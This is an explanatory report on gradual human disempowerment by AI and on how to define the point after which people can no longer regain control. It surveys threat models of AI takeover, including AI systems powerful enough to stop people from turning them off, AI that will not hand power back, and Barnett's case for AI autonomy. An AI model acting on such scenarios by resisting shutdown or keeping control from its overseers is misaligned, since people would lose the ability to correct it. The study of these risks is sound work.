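# The point of no return in gradual human disempowerment by AI

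## What gradual disempowerment by AI is

Gradual disempowerment is the slow loss of human influence over the economy, the state and culture as artificial intelligence (AI) replaces people in them, without any sudden seizure of power. Most of the debate about it goes back to *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues. The paper argues that incremental progress in AI could leave people unable to command resources or influence what happens to them, even if no AI system ever tries to take power. A version later appeared as a position paper, *Position* (2025), at ICML, a major machine learning conference. Position papers argue for a view and need not report experiments, and this one relies on reasoning about incentives and on historical comparison.

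The alarm is largely about the possibility that the shift might be permanent. A point of no return would be the time after which people have little chance of restoring human control with the actions still open to them. In October 2026 CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* introduced the subject to a general audience as perhaps the hardest AI catastrophe to stop. One researcher in the CBS report calls it "a civilization-scale problem". The researchers advise starting to prepare now, which assumes that any point of no return is still ahead.

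### The argument

Kulveit and colleagues observe that governments, markets and other large social systems are "fairly aligned", meaning that they broadly reward and produce outcomes people want. They attribute this partly to people's deliberate choices about how to vote and what to buy, and partly to implicit alignment, the tendency of institutions to serve people because they depend on people to function.

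An employer who cares nothing for the staff still needs them alive, trained and willing to come to work, which limits how badly the firm can treat them. Similarly, a government office's orders have no effect until officials carry them out. "Gradual Disempowerment" argues that people underrate this kind of alignment, which comes from institutions' need for people, because nobody has ever seen a society without it. Even regimes that seized property, revoked rights and committed genocide relied on people to keep going, which left people with some influence, and regimes that failed to meet basic needs eventually collapsed.

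AI could end society's reliance on people. "Gradual Disempowerment" predicts that machines will become more competitive than people at almost everything society needs done, from paid work and decision-making to art and even companionship. Managers who keep people in jobs that machines do better and more cheaply eventually lose their place to managers who switch. Each replacement can make sense to the person who orders it, so the overall result can come about without anyone wanting it.

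After that, *Gradual Disempowerment* argues, these systems drift away from serving people. An economy can grow without doing much for people. A state that lives mainly on taxes from AI profits has little incentive to make sure its citizens are represented. Culture is perhaps the least obvious case, but *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a reply that is sceptical of much else, considers it a strong point. Until now, cultures have had to keep people economically productive, and therefore alive, but that limit no longer applies once machines do the work.

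AI can also make existing problems worse. Social systems already reward some things that are bad for people, and AI systems may be better than human employees at doing those things. For example, a media company that earns more when its users stay up too late scrolling could use AI to keep them up even later.

The last step in the argument is that the economy, the state and public opinion influence one another. Voters who want to protect human jobs might turn to the law, or to public disapproval of companies that automate. But those companies have reason to spend their growing profits on lobbying and shaping opinion, which increases their profits further if it succeeds. People would normally use the state to correct the economy, and public opinion to correct the state. If all three drift away from human interests at once, these remedies weaken along with the systems they are meant to correct.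 This part of the argument bears most directly on whether disempowerment could be reversed.

### Losing a share and losing everything

The end state in the argument covers two different conditions. The first, relative disempowerment, means losing one's share of influence while staying well off. The standard example is the European landowning aristocracy, which dominated politics before the Industrial Revolution and had little influence a century or two later. Matthew Barnett (2025), in *The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy*, points out that many aristocrats still benefited from the change. Some invested in industry and grew richer.

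Absolute disempowerment means losing the ability to secure even basic needs, which could happen through competition for land and energy. In a discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment* on the web forum LessWrong, one participant argued that the land and energy needed to support a person could instead run AI systems that do far more valuable work. People with nothing to sell might then be outbid for food. Another participant replied that feeding everyone on Earth costs about 1% of world output, and that this share would fall as AI made the world richer. Keeping people alive would therefore be affordable, but it is unclear who would pay, and people without influence would depend on the goodwill of whoever held the money.

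Kulveit and colleagues think the process could end in absolute disempowerment, and that human extinction is a plausible result. The aristocrats' decline is a limited guide to this outcome because they lost their dominance to other humans, in an economy that still had to feed its workers.

### How it differs from a sudden takeover

Most accounts of AI catastrophe involve a dramatic event. ABC News' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (2026) mentions AI systems that design an unstoppable disease, start a nuclear war or turn the planet over to making paper clips. In the gradual scenario, nobody attacks anyone, and there may be no dramatic event. Gus Skorburg, in *Will AI Harm Us?* (2026), thinks today's systems are still too unreliable for a takeover, but that making them reliable will mostly mean rebuilding human work around them. He worries more about that rebuilding than about a rebellion.

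Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* that "gradual" makes sense only by comparison with the usual sudden scenario. The process need not be slow by the standards of ordinary politics.

The two scenarios also seem to call for different remedies. The main technical hope for preventing a takeover is alignment, which here means getting an AI system to do what its designers or operators intend. Kulveit and colleagues say that this is not enough to prevent gradual disempowerment. One of them, the computer scientist David Duvenaud, made the same case in an August 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin, and put the chance of losing much of what humanity values by 2100 at 70–80%. That figure is a personal judgement, and others who take the argument seriously put the danger much lower.

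The claim about alignment drew the sharpest objection on LessWrong. A critic asked why powerful people would let themselves lose power if AI systems do what their users want. Shareholders and officials, the critic argued, could ask their AI advisers which arrangements would leave them without control, and then refuse those arrangements. They could do this out of ordinary selfishness, without cooperating with one another or caring about humanity. Another sceptic asked how shareholders would lose their purchasing power, and wanted a simple story, plausible at each step, that ends with AI systems in charge instead of any human.

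Kulveit answered that organisations, rather than individuals, develop and deploy most AI, and that organisations serve human interests less than they appear to. A chief executive or a prime minister often ends up working for the institution while believing that the institution works for them. A co-author conceded that the objection was good and that the paper had not directly addressed it. This co-author thought the outcome depends on how hard it is for rivals to agree not to race each other, and said that if agreement is hard, people might "walk into a trap with eyes wide open".

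The critics are right that the argument as it stands does not show why *every* human being would lose control, as opposed to nearly everyone. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* similarly argues that the most convincing versions of the scenario either need misaligned AI or end with power in a few human hands. Whether a few people still control the machines matters a good deal for reversal, because they could in principle give some of that control back, though the difference might feel slight to everyone else.

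The economist Tyler Cowen raised a different doubt in Marginal Revolution's *Gradual Empowerment?* (2025). Cowen argues that any single person has always had almost no bargaining power against a society united against them, but that societies rarely unite in that way. Cowen expects AI systems to be just as divided, with those in China unlikely to conspire with those in America, and so expects checks and balances to last. This argument works better against a takeover than against gradual disempowerment, which needs no conspiracy. Competition between AI-run organisations would speed up the gradual process. Cowen also asks, "When were humans ever in control to begin with?" This question is harder to dismiss, because if people have only ever had partial control, then restoring human control can only mean restoring partial control.

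### Forerunners

People worried about gradual disempowerment by AI before it had that name. Nick Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, included a category of "whimpers" for catastrophes that unfold slowly. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2019), in *What failure looks like*, described a "slow-rolling catastrophe" in which machine learning gets ever better at delivering what people can measure, at the expense of what they care about. He also described a second, abrupt kind of failure, and added in the comments that the slow phase might last only about a year before AI systems took over outright. Ben Eisenpress (2024) used nearly the current name in the title of *Gradual AI Disempowerment*, published on the website of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, drew a more general distinction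 between decisive risks, which arrive in a single overwhelming event, and accumulative risks, which build up from smaller harms until together they pass a critical threshold.

### Whether it would be a loss

Not everyone agrees that human disempowerment would be bad. Barnett distinguishes violent disempowerment from a peaceful kind, in which humanity's share of wealth and authority shrinks while people keep their rights and live alongside AI systems in reasonable comfort. He sees no strong moral reason to prevent the peaceful kind, which he compares to parents letting their children grow up, become powerful and pursue their own goals. He argues that if an AI system has the kind of mind that would entitle a human to freedom, it should not be denied freedom because it runs on silicon.

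Barnett repeated the case under Kulveit's announcement of the paper on the Effective Altruism Forum, where Ian Turner asked what people would have left to trade once machines did nearly everything better. Barnett answered that people would still have property. Retired people live on savings and investments without working, and the law protects them even though the rest of society could easily overpower them. Turner doubted that human law could bind far more capable minds, any more than chimpanzees could have legislated to keep humans out of their forests. He added that if AI systems earn better returns on capital than people do, they might end up owning all of it, in which case relative disempowerment would lead to absolute disempowerment.

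Lukas Finnveden, replying to Barnett's original essay, questioned its first step. The aristocrats lost ground because other people earned wages. AI systems can be copied in any number, so competition would push their wages down to subsistence, and it is not obvious how they would grow rich unless the law helped them. Mowshowitz accepts that a future humans do not control could still be good, but thinks this would be very hard to arrange, and especially unlikely if people lose control unintentionally.

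Whether the shift can be reversed matters on either view. For those who fear disempowerment, it determines how long people have to act. Barnett would extend freedoms to AI systems cautiously and in steps, and would restrict systems that turned out to behave dangerously, which requires that someone still be able to impose the restrictions. A peaceful handover that people could not correct would be much riskier than the one he recommends.

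### "Effectively irreversible"

Kulveit and colleagues describe the possible loss of influence as "effectively irreversible", and elsewhere as global and permanent. They argue that the systems reinforce one another's drift, and that people lose the means of pushing back as institutions stop needing them. Christiano said in a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP that once people have handed their work to something like 100 billion AI "employees", they will eventually be unable to reverse the change, because almost everyone doing anything in the world will be an AI system that does not want them to.

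These are good reasons to expect the shift to become harder to reverse as it proceeds, but they don't show that it becomes permanent. A change can be very hard to reverse without being irreversible, and the difficulty can rise smoothly, with no single moment at which recovery stops being possible. Kulveit and colleagues do not claim to have found such a moment, and they list thresholds and tipping points among the open research questions.

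## What counts as a point of no return

An early definition of the point of no return for AI comes from *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*, by the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo (2020). He defined it as the day when people trying to reduce AI risk "lose the ability to significantly reduce" it. The definition grew out of career advice. People who worked on AI risk, or wanted to, often asked whether a plan that took years to pay off, such as a graduate degree, still made sense. Kokotajlo argued that they should plan around this day rather than the date when AI might take over. It could come years before any AI system governs anything, and years before milestones such as world output doubling within four years.

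Kokotajlo quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who makes a similar point about climate change. Its effects arrive long after the time to prevent them, so Ord recommends concentrating on the period when people can still act.

Kokotajlo describes three situations in which it would already be too late, even though no AI system held political power. In one, somebody has built a superhuman AI agent and still keeps it confined, but nobody knows how to make it safe. Rivals will soon build their own, and there is no time to convince them of the danger. Conquest might take years, but the only defence left would be another, equally unsafe AI system.

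In another case, weaker AI systems have spread through the economy. They make so much money that political opposition defeats any attempt to slow their development or keep them out of positions of power. People wish they had built a political movement earlier, when the opposition was weaker.

In the remaining example, AI is good at persuasion and not much else, and propaganda has made public debate so tribal that no government or AI project will take the risks seriously. Kokotajlo adds that the community of people working on AI risk might also break up or get worse at finding the truth.

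Kokotajlo's example of AI spreading through the economy closely resembles gradual disempowerment, though he wrote it more than four years before Kulveit and colleagues published the paper of that name. In it, people lose the political chance to change course without any machine having defeated them. He also allows that people might lose influence gradually over several years, and that this loss might already have begun. In a later edit, he distinguished points of no return caused by AI from those that a nuclear war or a pandemic might cause. Forecasts about AI concern only the first kind, but someone choosing a career should consider both.

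### The falling ball

In LessWrong's review of posts from 2020, one user criticized Kokotajlo's *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*. The reviewer accepted that the time to prevent an event comes before the event, but objected that Kokotajlo wrote about the point of no return as though it were a fact about the world, when it depends on what somebody is able to do.

The reviewer's example was a one-kilogram ball falling under gravity. When does it become impossible to stop the ball from hitting the ground? The question has no answer until someone specifies a way of stopping it. The ball gains 9.8 units of momentum (kilogram-metres per second) each second, so if the only tool is a net that can hold up to X units, the last chance comes X/9.8 seconds into the fall. A net that holds 19.6 units gives two seconds. A net twice as strong gives four, provided the ball has not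 landed by then. (The review gave the strength of the net as a force, but the sum works for momentum.)

Because the point of no return depends on the strength of the net, nobody can look up the date first and then use it to decide how strong a net to buy. Likewise, people cannot treat the deadline for preventing gradual disempowerment as given, because better laws or more people able to work without AI might push it back.

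Kokotajlo agreed, and replied that the post had defined the point relative to a "we", a group whose influence could shrink drastically. The reviewer still argued that real-world influence is so complicated that there is probably no identifiable point, and that finding one would be surprising and need an explanation. In the reviewer's view, someone pessimistic about AI should think that most of the chances have already gone. Some were lost when OpenAI started, some when the mathematician Norbert Wiener did not drop everything in 1960 to work on alignment, and some when the ancient Greeks failed to discover natural selection.

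Kokotajlo answered that his definition rules these cases out. It measures loss against people's current influence, so the point of no return comes when they lose most of the influence they still have, no matter how much more they had five years earlier.

Measuring loss against the present deals with the ancient Greeks, but it works poorly for slow loss because the present keeps moving. Suppose a group loses a fifth of its influence every year. After ten years it has about 11% of what it started with. Yet someone who compares each year only with the one before will never see a loss of more than a fifth, and could go on believing that the drastic loss is still to come. A definition suited to gradual disempowerment therefore needs a fixed baseline.

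Another participant in the review pointed out that, in an extreme sense, it is never too late, because somebody "could" always type in the code for a safe superintelligence. Nobody knows what to type, so a useful definition has to exclude this possibility. The same participant defended the core claim of Kokotajlo's post, that people's influence will shrink well before any final catastrophe and that plans which assume otherwise will not make sense.

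The choice of group matters as much as the choice of actions, and Kokotajlo has not always chosen the same one. Commenting on the Effective Altruism Forum as kokotajlod, he described "too late" as the time when there is no longer "a realistic hope of humanity coordinating" to change course. Humanity is a much larger group than the people who work on AI risk, and it could still be able to change course after those people had lost their chance to influence the outcome. For example, a serious accident might persuade governments to act after they had ignored those people's advice for years.

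The term was still causing problems in September 2022, when a LessWrong post appeared with the title "Replacement for PONR concept" (PONR is short for point of no return). An alternative is to consider a period instead of a date. *What's going on with 'crunch time'?* describes the decisions that people can influence as spread over time in an unknown pattern. Many important decisions might fall close together, in what people call crunch time, or they might be thinly scattered. A takeover might also suddenly end people's chance to influence decisions. Gradual disempowerment would presumably involve decisions spread over a long time, many of them dull, about which jobs and powers to give to machines. It could still have a crunch time if, say, several large governments automated their armies in the same few years.

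### Hard and soft points

An essay shared on LessWrong in 2025 proposed two points of no return. The hard point comes when AI systems are powerful and intelligent enough to stop people from turning them off. The soft point comes when people could still turn the systems off but won't want to, perhaps because the economy, the armed forces or their own romantic relationships are too entangled with AI. The author thinks the soft point is roughly as hard to recover from as the hard one, and quite likely to arrive first.

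The soft point is more relevant here because it does not require any AI system to resist being shut down. If a country's hospitals and banks would stop working within a day of a shutdown, its government has a strong reason not to order one.

Readers of the essay disagreed about whether a point of no return had already passed. One thought the soft point clearly had. Another brought up GPT-4o, which OpenAI withdrew when it released GPT-5 and then brought back for paying users because the public liked it. This reader did not count the episode as a point of no return, and would have kept the term for the time when even the people in power can no longer find out that an AI system has the wrong goals, or can no longer act on what they find. The episode shows that users' attachment can undo a decision to retire a system, but it is weak evidence of a point of no return because OpenAI gave way to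 customers and could still change its mind.

A more serious objection concerned political will. The essay described the soft point as the stage at which too little geopolitical will remains to switch the systems off. One commenter pointed out that political will fluctuates. There may be none this year and plenty after an election or a disaster. Because it can return, its absence seems a poor basis for a point of no return.

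The author clarified that the soft point arrives when everything has become so captive that no independent will to govern is left, not just when nobody wants to regulate AI at the moment.

This version avoids the objection, but it is much harder to establish. It is easy to observe that a parliament is unwilling to regulate AI this year, but showing that it can never become willing again requires a reason that holds for every later year. Perhaps AI companies would finance every party that could win, or officials would get all their advice about AI from AI. Either would make the parliament less likely to change its mind, though it is not clear that either would rule that out.

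The two also argued about examples. The author believed some opportunities had already gone. A single member of the G20 group of large economies could once have made it a priority to ban superintelligence on its own, and any Western country could have led a collective fight against the big technology companies. The commenter thought both were still possible. China's leader might decide superintelligence had to be stopped and demand negotiations under threat of nuclear war. Voters might elect opponents of AI if it wrecked the job market and the state did too little to help, although four years is a long wait when AI is moving quickly. The commenter conceded that these scenarios were unpleasant and might fail anyway. They partly disagreed about which actions to count. The point of no return comes later for someone who accepts a threat of nuclear war as a way to regain control than for someone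 who would never consider it.

### A working definition

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes that gradual disempowerment still needs a formal framework that defines it clearly, even for military AI alone. Its point of no return needs one too. The working definition below is this report's own and is meant to make explicit what people were arguing about in the discussions above.

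Let R(t) be the best chance that a stated group has, at time t, of restoring human control over a stated function within a set period and at no more than a set cost. "Best" means that the group chooses the most promising action open to it. In symbols:

R(t) = the maximum, over actions a open to the group at time t, of P(control restored by time t + h, at a cost of at most c, given a)

Here P stands for probability, h is the set period and c is the permitted cost. The point of no return is the first time after which R(t) stays below a chosen level, such as 0.5 or 0.1.

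An action is open to a group only if its members could realistically think of it and carry it out. This excludes typing in the code for a safe superintelligence, because they wouldn't know what to type. Waiting also counts as an action, and will sometimes be the best one.

"Human control" can usefully be based on setting goals and achieving them, as in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026). A parliament whose laws nobody carries out can set goals but cannot achieve them. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) warns that formal authority could persist after effective influence has disappeared. Restoring control therefore has to mean restoring people's actual effect on what happens. Since people have only ever had partial control, anyone using the definition should say how much would have to be restored.

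Suppose the function is running the financial system, and the group is the governments of the ten largest economies. They are prepared to spend 1% of their yearly output on taking back control and want to finish within five years. In this invented example, R is 0.9 in the first year, falls to 0.7, 0.4, 0.15 and 0.05 over the next four, and stays low afterwards. If the chosen level is 0.5, the point of no return is in year 3, when R drops below 0.5 for good. If the level is 0.1, it is in year 5. Two people could agree about every fact and still place the point of no return two years apart because one chose a higher level.

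Changing the permitted cost or the group also changes the date. The table includes invented values for the same governments willing to spend 10% of output, and for the voters of one of the countries acting alone.

| | Ten governments, 1% of output | Ten governments, 10% of output | Voters of one country, 1% of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| Year 2 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.40 |
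| Year 3 | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.20 |
| Year 4 | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.08 |
| Year 5 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| Point of no return at level 0.5 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 2 |
| Point of no return at level 0.1 | Year 5 | After year 5, if at all | Year 4 |

At a level of 0.5, the voters run out of time a year before the governments do, and the larger budget gives the governments an extra year. A larger budget can never make the point of no return come earlier, because governments with 10% of output available could still do everything they could do with 1%. The same is true of giving a group more options or more time to finish, and of the stronger net in the falling-ball example. A claim such as "it will be too late by 2035" therefore means very little unless it specifies who would be acting and what they would be willing to give up.

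Under this definition, the word "point" seems justified when R falls suddenly. In the example, R falls over several years, so the date depends heavily on the chosen level. If R instead fell from 0.9 to 0.05 in a single year, every level between those two values would give the same date, and people with very different standards for hopelessness would agree on it. The LessWrong reviewer said that an identifiable point of no return would be a surprising fact about the world, and a sudden drop like this would be such a fact. Whether gradual disempowerment includes one is an empirical question, and the definition works either way.

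The definition includes the word "stays" because the chance of recovery can rise as well as fall. If R were 0.9, 0.4, 0.7, 0.15 and 0.05 over five years, it would drop below 0.5 in year 2 and recover in year 3, perhaps because an election brought in a government that wanted to act. The point of no return at a level of 0.5 would then be year 4. A longer set period h smooths out many of these dips, because R in a bad year then includes the chance that political will improves in time. The drawback is that the point of no return depends on later values of R, so someone in year 2 would know that R was low but could only guess whether it would stay low.

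A low R is also a weaker condition than permanence. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* says permanence requires that people have permanently lost any realistic means of restoring their influence.

The two ideas can be far apart. Suppose a group can make one attempt a year to regain control, each with a 5% chance of success. If the attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in twenty years would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Real attempts would hardly be independent, because whatever defeated the first would probably still be there for the second, so the true chance could be much lower. But a group with little chance of regaining control within one year may have a fair chance within twenty, so the definition has to specify the period. For the same reason, Kulveit and colleagues' phrase "effectively irreversible" is best read as a claim that R would be very low even over long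 periods and at high permitted costs.

Kokotajlo's definition concerns whether people could still reduce the risk of a future takeover, while R measures whether they could undo a transfer of control that has already at least partly happened. People can lose one of these abilities and keep the other. For example, foreign competition might leave a country unable to stop its banks from adopting AI, but the country might still be able to take back some of the decisions after a financial crash.

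### Why control might not come back

*Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), from the research organisation RAND, includes a hypothetical end state in which people have already lost control of collective decisions. RAND policy researcher Benjamin Boudreaux gives three reasons this state could be irreversible. The AI systems in charge would have to decide to hand power back, and they might not. People would have grown dependent on AI and might lack the skills to use an opportunity to regain control. AI would also be embedded in so many decision-making structures that removing it would be very costly and complex.

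These obstacles lower R in different ways. If AI systems have to consent, money and patience may not help, because the group needs an action that works without the systems' agreement. This case is close to the hard point from the 2025 essay. It also requires the strongest assumption about AI, which is that the systems don't do what their operators intend. If they did, they would hand back control when the operators asked, and the difficulty would lie with the operators.

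Lost skills are mainly a problem of time. A government with no one left who can audit a bank without AI could in principle train some people, so a longer set period should raise R, as long as someone still knows enough to teach them. Whether the losses from removal are an obstacle depends on what the group will accept. Losses that seem absurd in an ordinary year might seem reasonable after a catastrophe, as the losses of war do to a country under attack. Both obstacles can arise even if no AI system has goals of its own, and they are probably the more important two for gradual disempowerment, at least in the early stages.

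The obstacles can also combine. A government might have the money and trained staff to remove AI from its tax office and run the office by hand, but only if it did not have to do the same for its courts and electricity grid in the same year. Assessing each recovery separately could make recovery look easier than it is if they all depend on the same few experts.

These obstacles will grow faster in some places than in others, so different functions may pass their points of no return at different times. A school that uses AI to mark essays can go back to teachers next term because it still employs them, but an air force whose aircraft have no cockpits cannot put pilots back in them. Moon and Boudreaux (2026), in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, recommend minimum levels of human participation in high-stakes decisions, based on how reversible each domain needs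 to be.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* observes that people can lose control at a lower, less crucial level while keeping it at a higher one. For example, a hospital might become unable to read scans without AI while the health ministry could still pay to train new radiologists. The hospital, acting alone, would have passed its point of no return for reading scans, but the ministry would not have.

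Recovering hospitals, schools and banks mostly depends on government, rather than the reverse. If a country lost control of its ministries and its legislature, it could no longer take many of the actions that might have rescued those institutions, and R would fall for all of them at once. A whole society would therefore reach a point of no return when people could no longer recover the functions they need in order to recover the others, which would probably include lawmaking, public finance and command of the police and the army. That point is unlikely to come as soon as the first function becomes unrecoverable, but it could come before the last one does.

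## Why each transfer of work to AI makes the next one harder to undo

A ratchet is a process in which each step forward makes it harder to step back. In terms of the working definition, it lowers R by making control harder to restore, until restoring it would require more sacrifice than the group is willing to make. Several ratchets could act on the same firm or ministry at once, and they would have different causes and need different remedies.

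### The production web

The fullest account of how ratchets could combine is a fictional story by Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley. It appeared in 2021 in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. Critch and Russell published a longer version in *TASRA* (2023).

In the story, technology companies sell a "management assistant" that reads a firm's accounts and messages and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers discover it can run their staff directly. Firms that rely on it close deals faster and charge less, and those that insist on keeping people fall behind. One company adapts the software to do engineering, including upgrades to the assistant. Most people who lose their jobs get generous severance, prices fall, and life improves in almost every country.

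The automated firms can deal with one another faster than with firms where a person has to approve each contract. Companies in materials, construction, utilities and freight start trading with manufacturers whose robots can build almost anything. Together they form a closed loop, called the production web, that makes everything it needs and can keep running without outside supplies. Regulators can't follow its transactions, and even the companies' own boards can't tell whether the companies are serving people or just keeping them content.

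By the time people agree that the web is harming them, they depend on it for basic needs. In Critch and Russell's version, even a well-organised shutdown leads to decades of economic dislocation and possibly famine. The alternatives are a war against the companies or extinction.

Critch wrote several versions in which the steps happen in a different order. Engineers automate their jobs before managers do, or banks automate to keep up with digital currencies instead of losing business to them. Every version ends the same way, because competition rewards whoever removes the next person from the process. Critch compares this to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and that person catches up. Similarly, the overall trend toward automation would continue if one company were closed or one AI system corrected.

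A story can show that a series of steps fits together, but not that it is likely. The weakest step is probably when the companies stop needing customers. Early on they earn their money by selling to people, and neither version explains in much detail how they come to do without that income, or why their owners would let them (the discussion of routes back returns to the reply that obedient AI would keep serving its owners). But even if the companies still sold everything to people, stopping them would be painful once they supplied most of the food and electricity and the firms that used to do so had shut.

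### Competition between firms

Once AI can do the same work for less, competition makes it hard for firms to go back to human workers. Kulveit and colleagues point out that a firm can copy an AI system for the cost of the computing, whereas a human expert needs years of training. Employing people also involves minimum wages, safety rules and social security payments, most of which have no equivalent for AI. A firm that keeps strict human oversight may therefore be slower and more expensive than its competitors.

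Once rivals have lowered their prices, a firm that returns to human work loses money. Suppose AI cuts the cost of making a product from 100 to 90 for every firm in an industry, and competition lowers the selling price by the same amount, to 90. The firms make no more profit than before, but one that goes back to human work would spend 100 to make a product it has to sell for 90.

If all the firms went back together, customers would pay about 11% more and no firm would lose business to another. A rule or agreement that binds all the competitors could therefore let them go back. Governments already limit how many hours lorry drivers may work, which costs money without favouring one haulier over another. Critch suggests reducing competitive pressure to a "tolerable level", though he admits that nobody has yet worked out that level for any particular industry.

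Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, says it is under this kind of pressure. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the prospectus for its stock market listing, reports that the core of its business plan is "closing the loop", which means using each model to help build the next. The company claims that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) argues that one laboratory pausing alone would mainly change which laboratory was ahead. Anthropic has an interest in both conclusions, but the same reasoning applies to any firm whose competitors have cut their costs.

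Competition discourages firms from moving work back from AI to people only while AI is better value. If an AI system annoys customers or makes expensive mistakes, competition favours the firms that kept their staff.

### Competition between states

No authority can impose a rule on all governments the way a government can on all the firms in its territory. In one of Critch's versions, some countries loosen their regulations to attract production-web companies, and their economies boom. Stricter countries then have to loosen theirs too or decline in importance. Foreign competition can therefore undo rules that would have freed domestic firms from the pressure to compete with each other in this way.

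Military rivalry also discourages governments from taking work back from AI. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) quotes David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, as saying that "the United States must win the AI race" to remain the leading economic and military power. A government that believes this is likely to see taking work back as losing the race. It may also have domestic reasons to keep AI officials, since, as Kulveit and colleagues note, those that remain under control don't take bribes, build their own power bases or refuse orders on principle.

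To undo these transfers of work, states would need an agreement that each could check the others were keeping. Anthropic's essay says a verifiable pause in AI development would be hard to achieve because training runs are easier to hide than missile silos, the computers have many other uses, and a country that cheated could take the lead. The essay cites the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty as evidence that states can verify limits on complex technology, but adds that such arrangements took decades to build.

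A government that took back air defence or cyber security from AI while its rivals did not might give them a real advantage. Most public administration does not carry this risk. Returning tax inspection to human staff, for example, would not cause a country to lose a war. It would mean higher costs and slower service, which a rich country can bear.

### Investment that people cannot get back

Anthropic has committed to buy roughly $800 billion of computing power, according to Mowshowitz. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion. At that rate, revenue would take about twelve years to match the commitments. Revenue had grown 45% in three months, so the company presumably expects to match them much sooner, but that growth depends on customers handing over more work. A company with commitments this large has good reason to oppose any law that would give the work back to people.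 Critch and Russell compare the AI industry to the fossil fuel industry, which people built and now struggle to regulate because oil companies interfere with the regulators.

Customers also invest when they rebuild their own work around the machines, as they have in financial markets. On 6 May 2010, a large sell order set off selling by trading algorithms, and US share prices collapsed and recovered in less than half an hour. Roughly $1 trillion of market value disappeared for a few minutes. Chin treats this "Flash Crash" as a precedent for gradual loss of control, because the crash was sudden but the move to automated trading had taken years.

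Critch and Russell mention that people were able to step in afterwards and reverse the damage. US regulators then introduced pauses in trading for individual shares whose prices moved too fast, but they left the trading algorithms in place. People can evidently get better at repairing the accidents that delegation causes without getting better at ending the delegation.

### How far the price must rise before a firm goes back

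This kind of investment produces hysteresis, meaning that the system does not return to its earlier state when the condition that changed it is removed.

Suppose a firm pays $100,000 a year to have its staff process invoices, then switches to an AI service that charges $90,000, saving $10,000 a year. It lets the staff go, gives up their office and stops maintaining the software they used, so restoring the old process would cost $60,000.

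Now the price of AI rises to 100. The saving has gone, but the firm stays with AI, because it would have to spend 60 to gain nothing. Let p be the new yearly price of AI and n the number of years the firm expects it to last. Staying costs an extra p − 100 each year, so, ignoring interest, going back pays only if

n × (p − 100) > 60, which means p > 100 + 60/n

| Years the firm expects the new price to last | Going back pays if AI costs more than | Rise from the original 90 |
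|---|---|---|
| 1 | 160 | 78% |
| 2 | 130 | 44% |
| 3 | 120 | 33% |
| 5 | 112 | 24% |
| 10 | 106 | 18% |

At a price of 110, AI costs the firm 10 a year more than the old process, as much as it used to save. Switching back costs 60, so the firm would do it only if it expected that price to last more than six years. If the firm also counted interest, it would wait for an even higher price, because it has to pay the 60 immediately and the savings come later.

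When AI costs between 100 and the higher threshold, the firm's choice depends on whether it has already adopted AI. For example, if AI costs 105 and firms plan five years ahead, a firm that never adopted AI will keep its staff, while an otherwise identical firm that did adopt it will keep the AI.

The example also shows why prevention can be cheaper than reversal. A tax of just over 10 a year on the AI service would have stopped the firm from adopting it. Once the old process is gone, getting the firm to switch back takes a tax of more than 22 a year, and the firm has to believe that the tax will last for five years. The government could pay the 60 itself, but it would still need a tax of more than 10 a year to keep the firm from switching straight back to AI.

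Uncertainty makes firms even slower to return, as the economist Avinash Dixit showed in 1989 for investment decisions in general. Suppose AI's price jumps to 125 and after a year is equally likely to fall back to 90 or stay at 125. Waiting costs the firm an extra 25 this year, but it also gives the firm a one-in-two chance of never having to spend the 60. That chance is worth 30 on average, so the firm waits. If it knew the price would stay at 125 for five years, it would go back immediately.

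Real firms will have different figures, and the 60 will probably change over time as former employees take other jobs and forget what they knew. More seriously, the firm's calculation leaves out human influence.

### Path dependence and networks

Other people's choices can have a similar effect even on a firm or person that has invested nothing. Economists call a process path dependent when its result depends on the order of events as well as the merits of the options. In the standard example, which the economic historian Paul David gave in 1985, typists learned the QWERTY keyboard because most offices had it, and offices bought it because most typists knew it. David argued that early accidents had locked in an inferior layout for about a century.

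The economist W. Brian Arthur modeled this idea mathematically in 1989. In his model, two technologies, A and B, compete, and each becomes more valuable as more people adopt it, which economists call increasing returns. Customers arrive in random order, some initially preferring A and others B. Suppose that, before counting earlier adopters, one customer would get 4 units more value from A than from B, and that each earlier adopter adds 0.1 to the value of the technology they chose. Once B is more than 40 adopters ahead, this customer chooses B. If no other customer prefers A more strongly, everyone chooses B from then on. This can happen even if A would have served people better had it got ahead first.

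AI services may get better as more people use them, because revenue from today's users pays for better models and other companies write software to work with the popular ones. The human alternative also gets more expensive per person as people leave it. A staffed counter that costs $1 million a year and serves 100,000 people costs $10 per person. If only 5,000 people still use it, it costs $200 per person, and somebody will propose closing it.

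Kulveit and colleagues expect the same in culture. As AI systems handle more conversation and entertainment, people who avoid them miss more of what everyone else is doing. Some parts of culture might become impossible to take part in without AI, much as people already need lawyers to deal with the courts. A legal right to deal with a human official or send in a paper form would let people keep using public services without AI. That right would have to be in place before the staffed counters close, and taxpayers would have to accept the rising cost per user.

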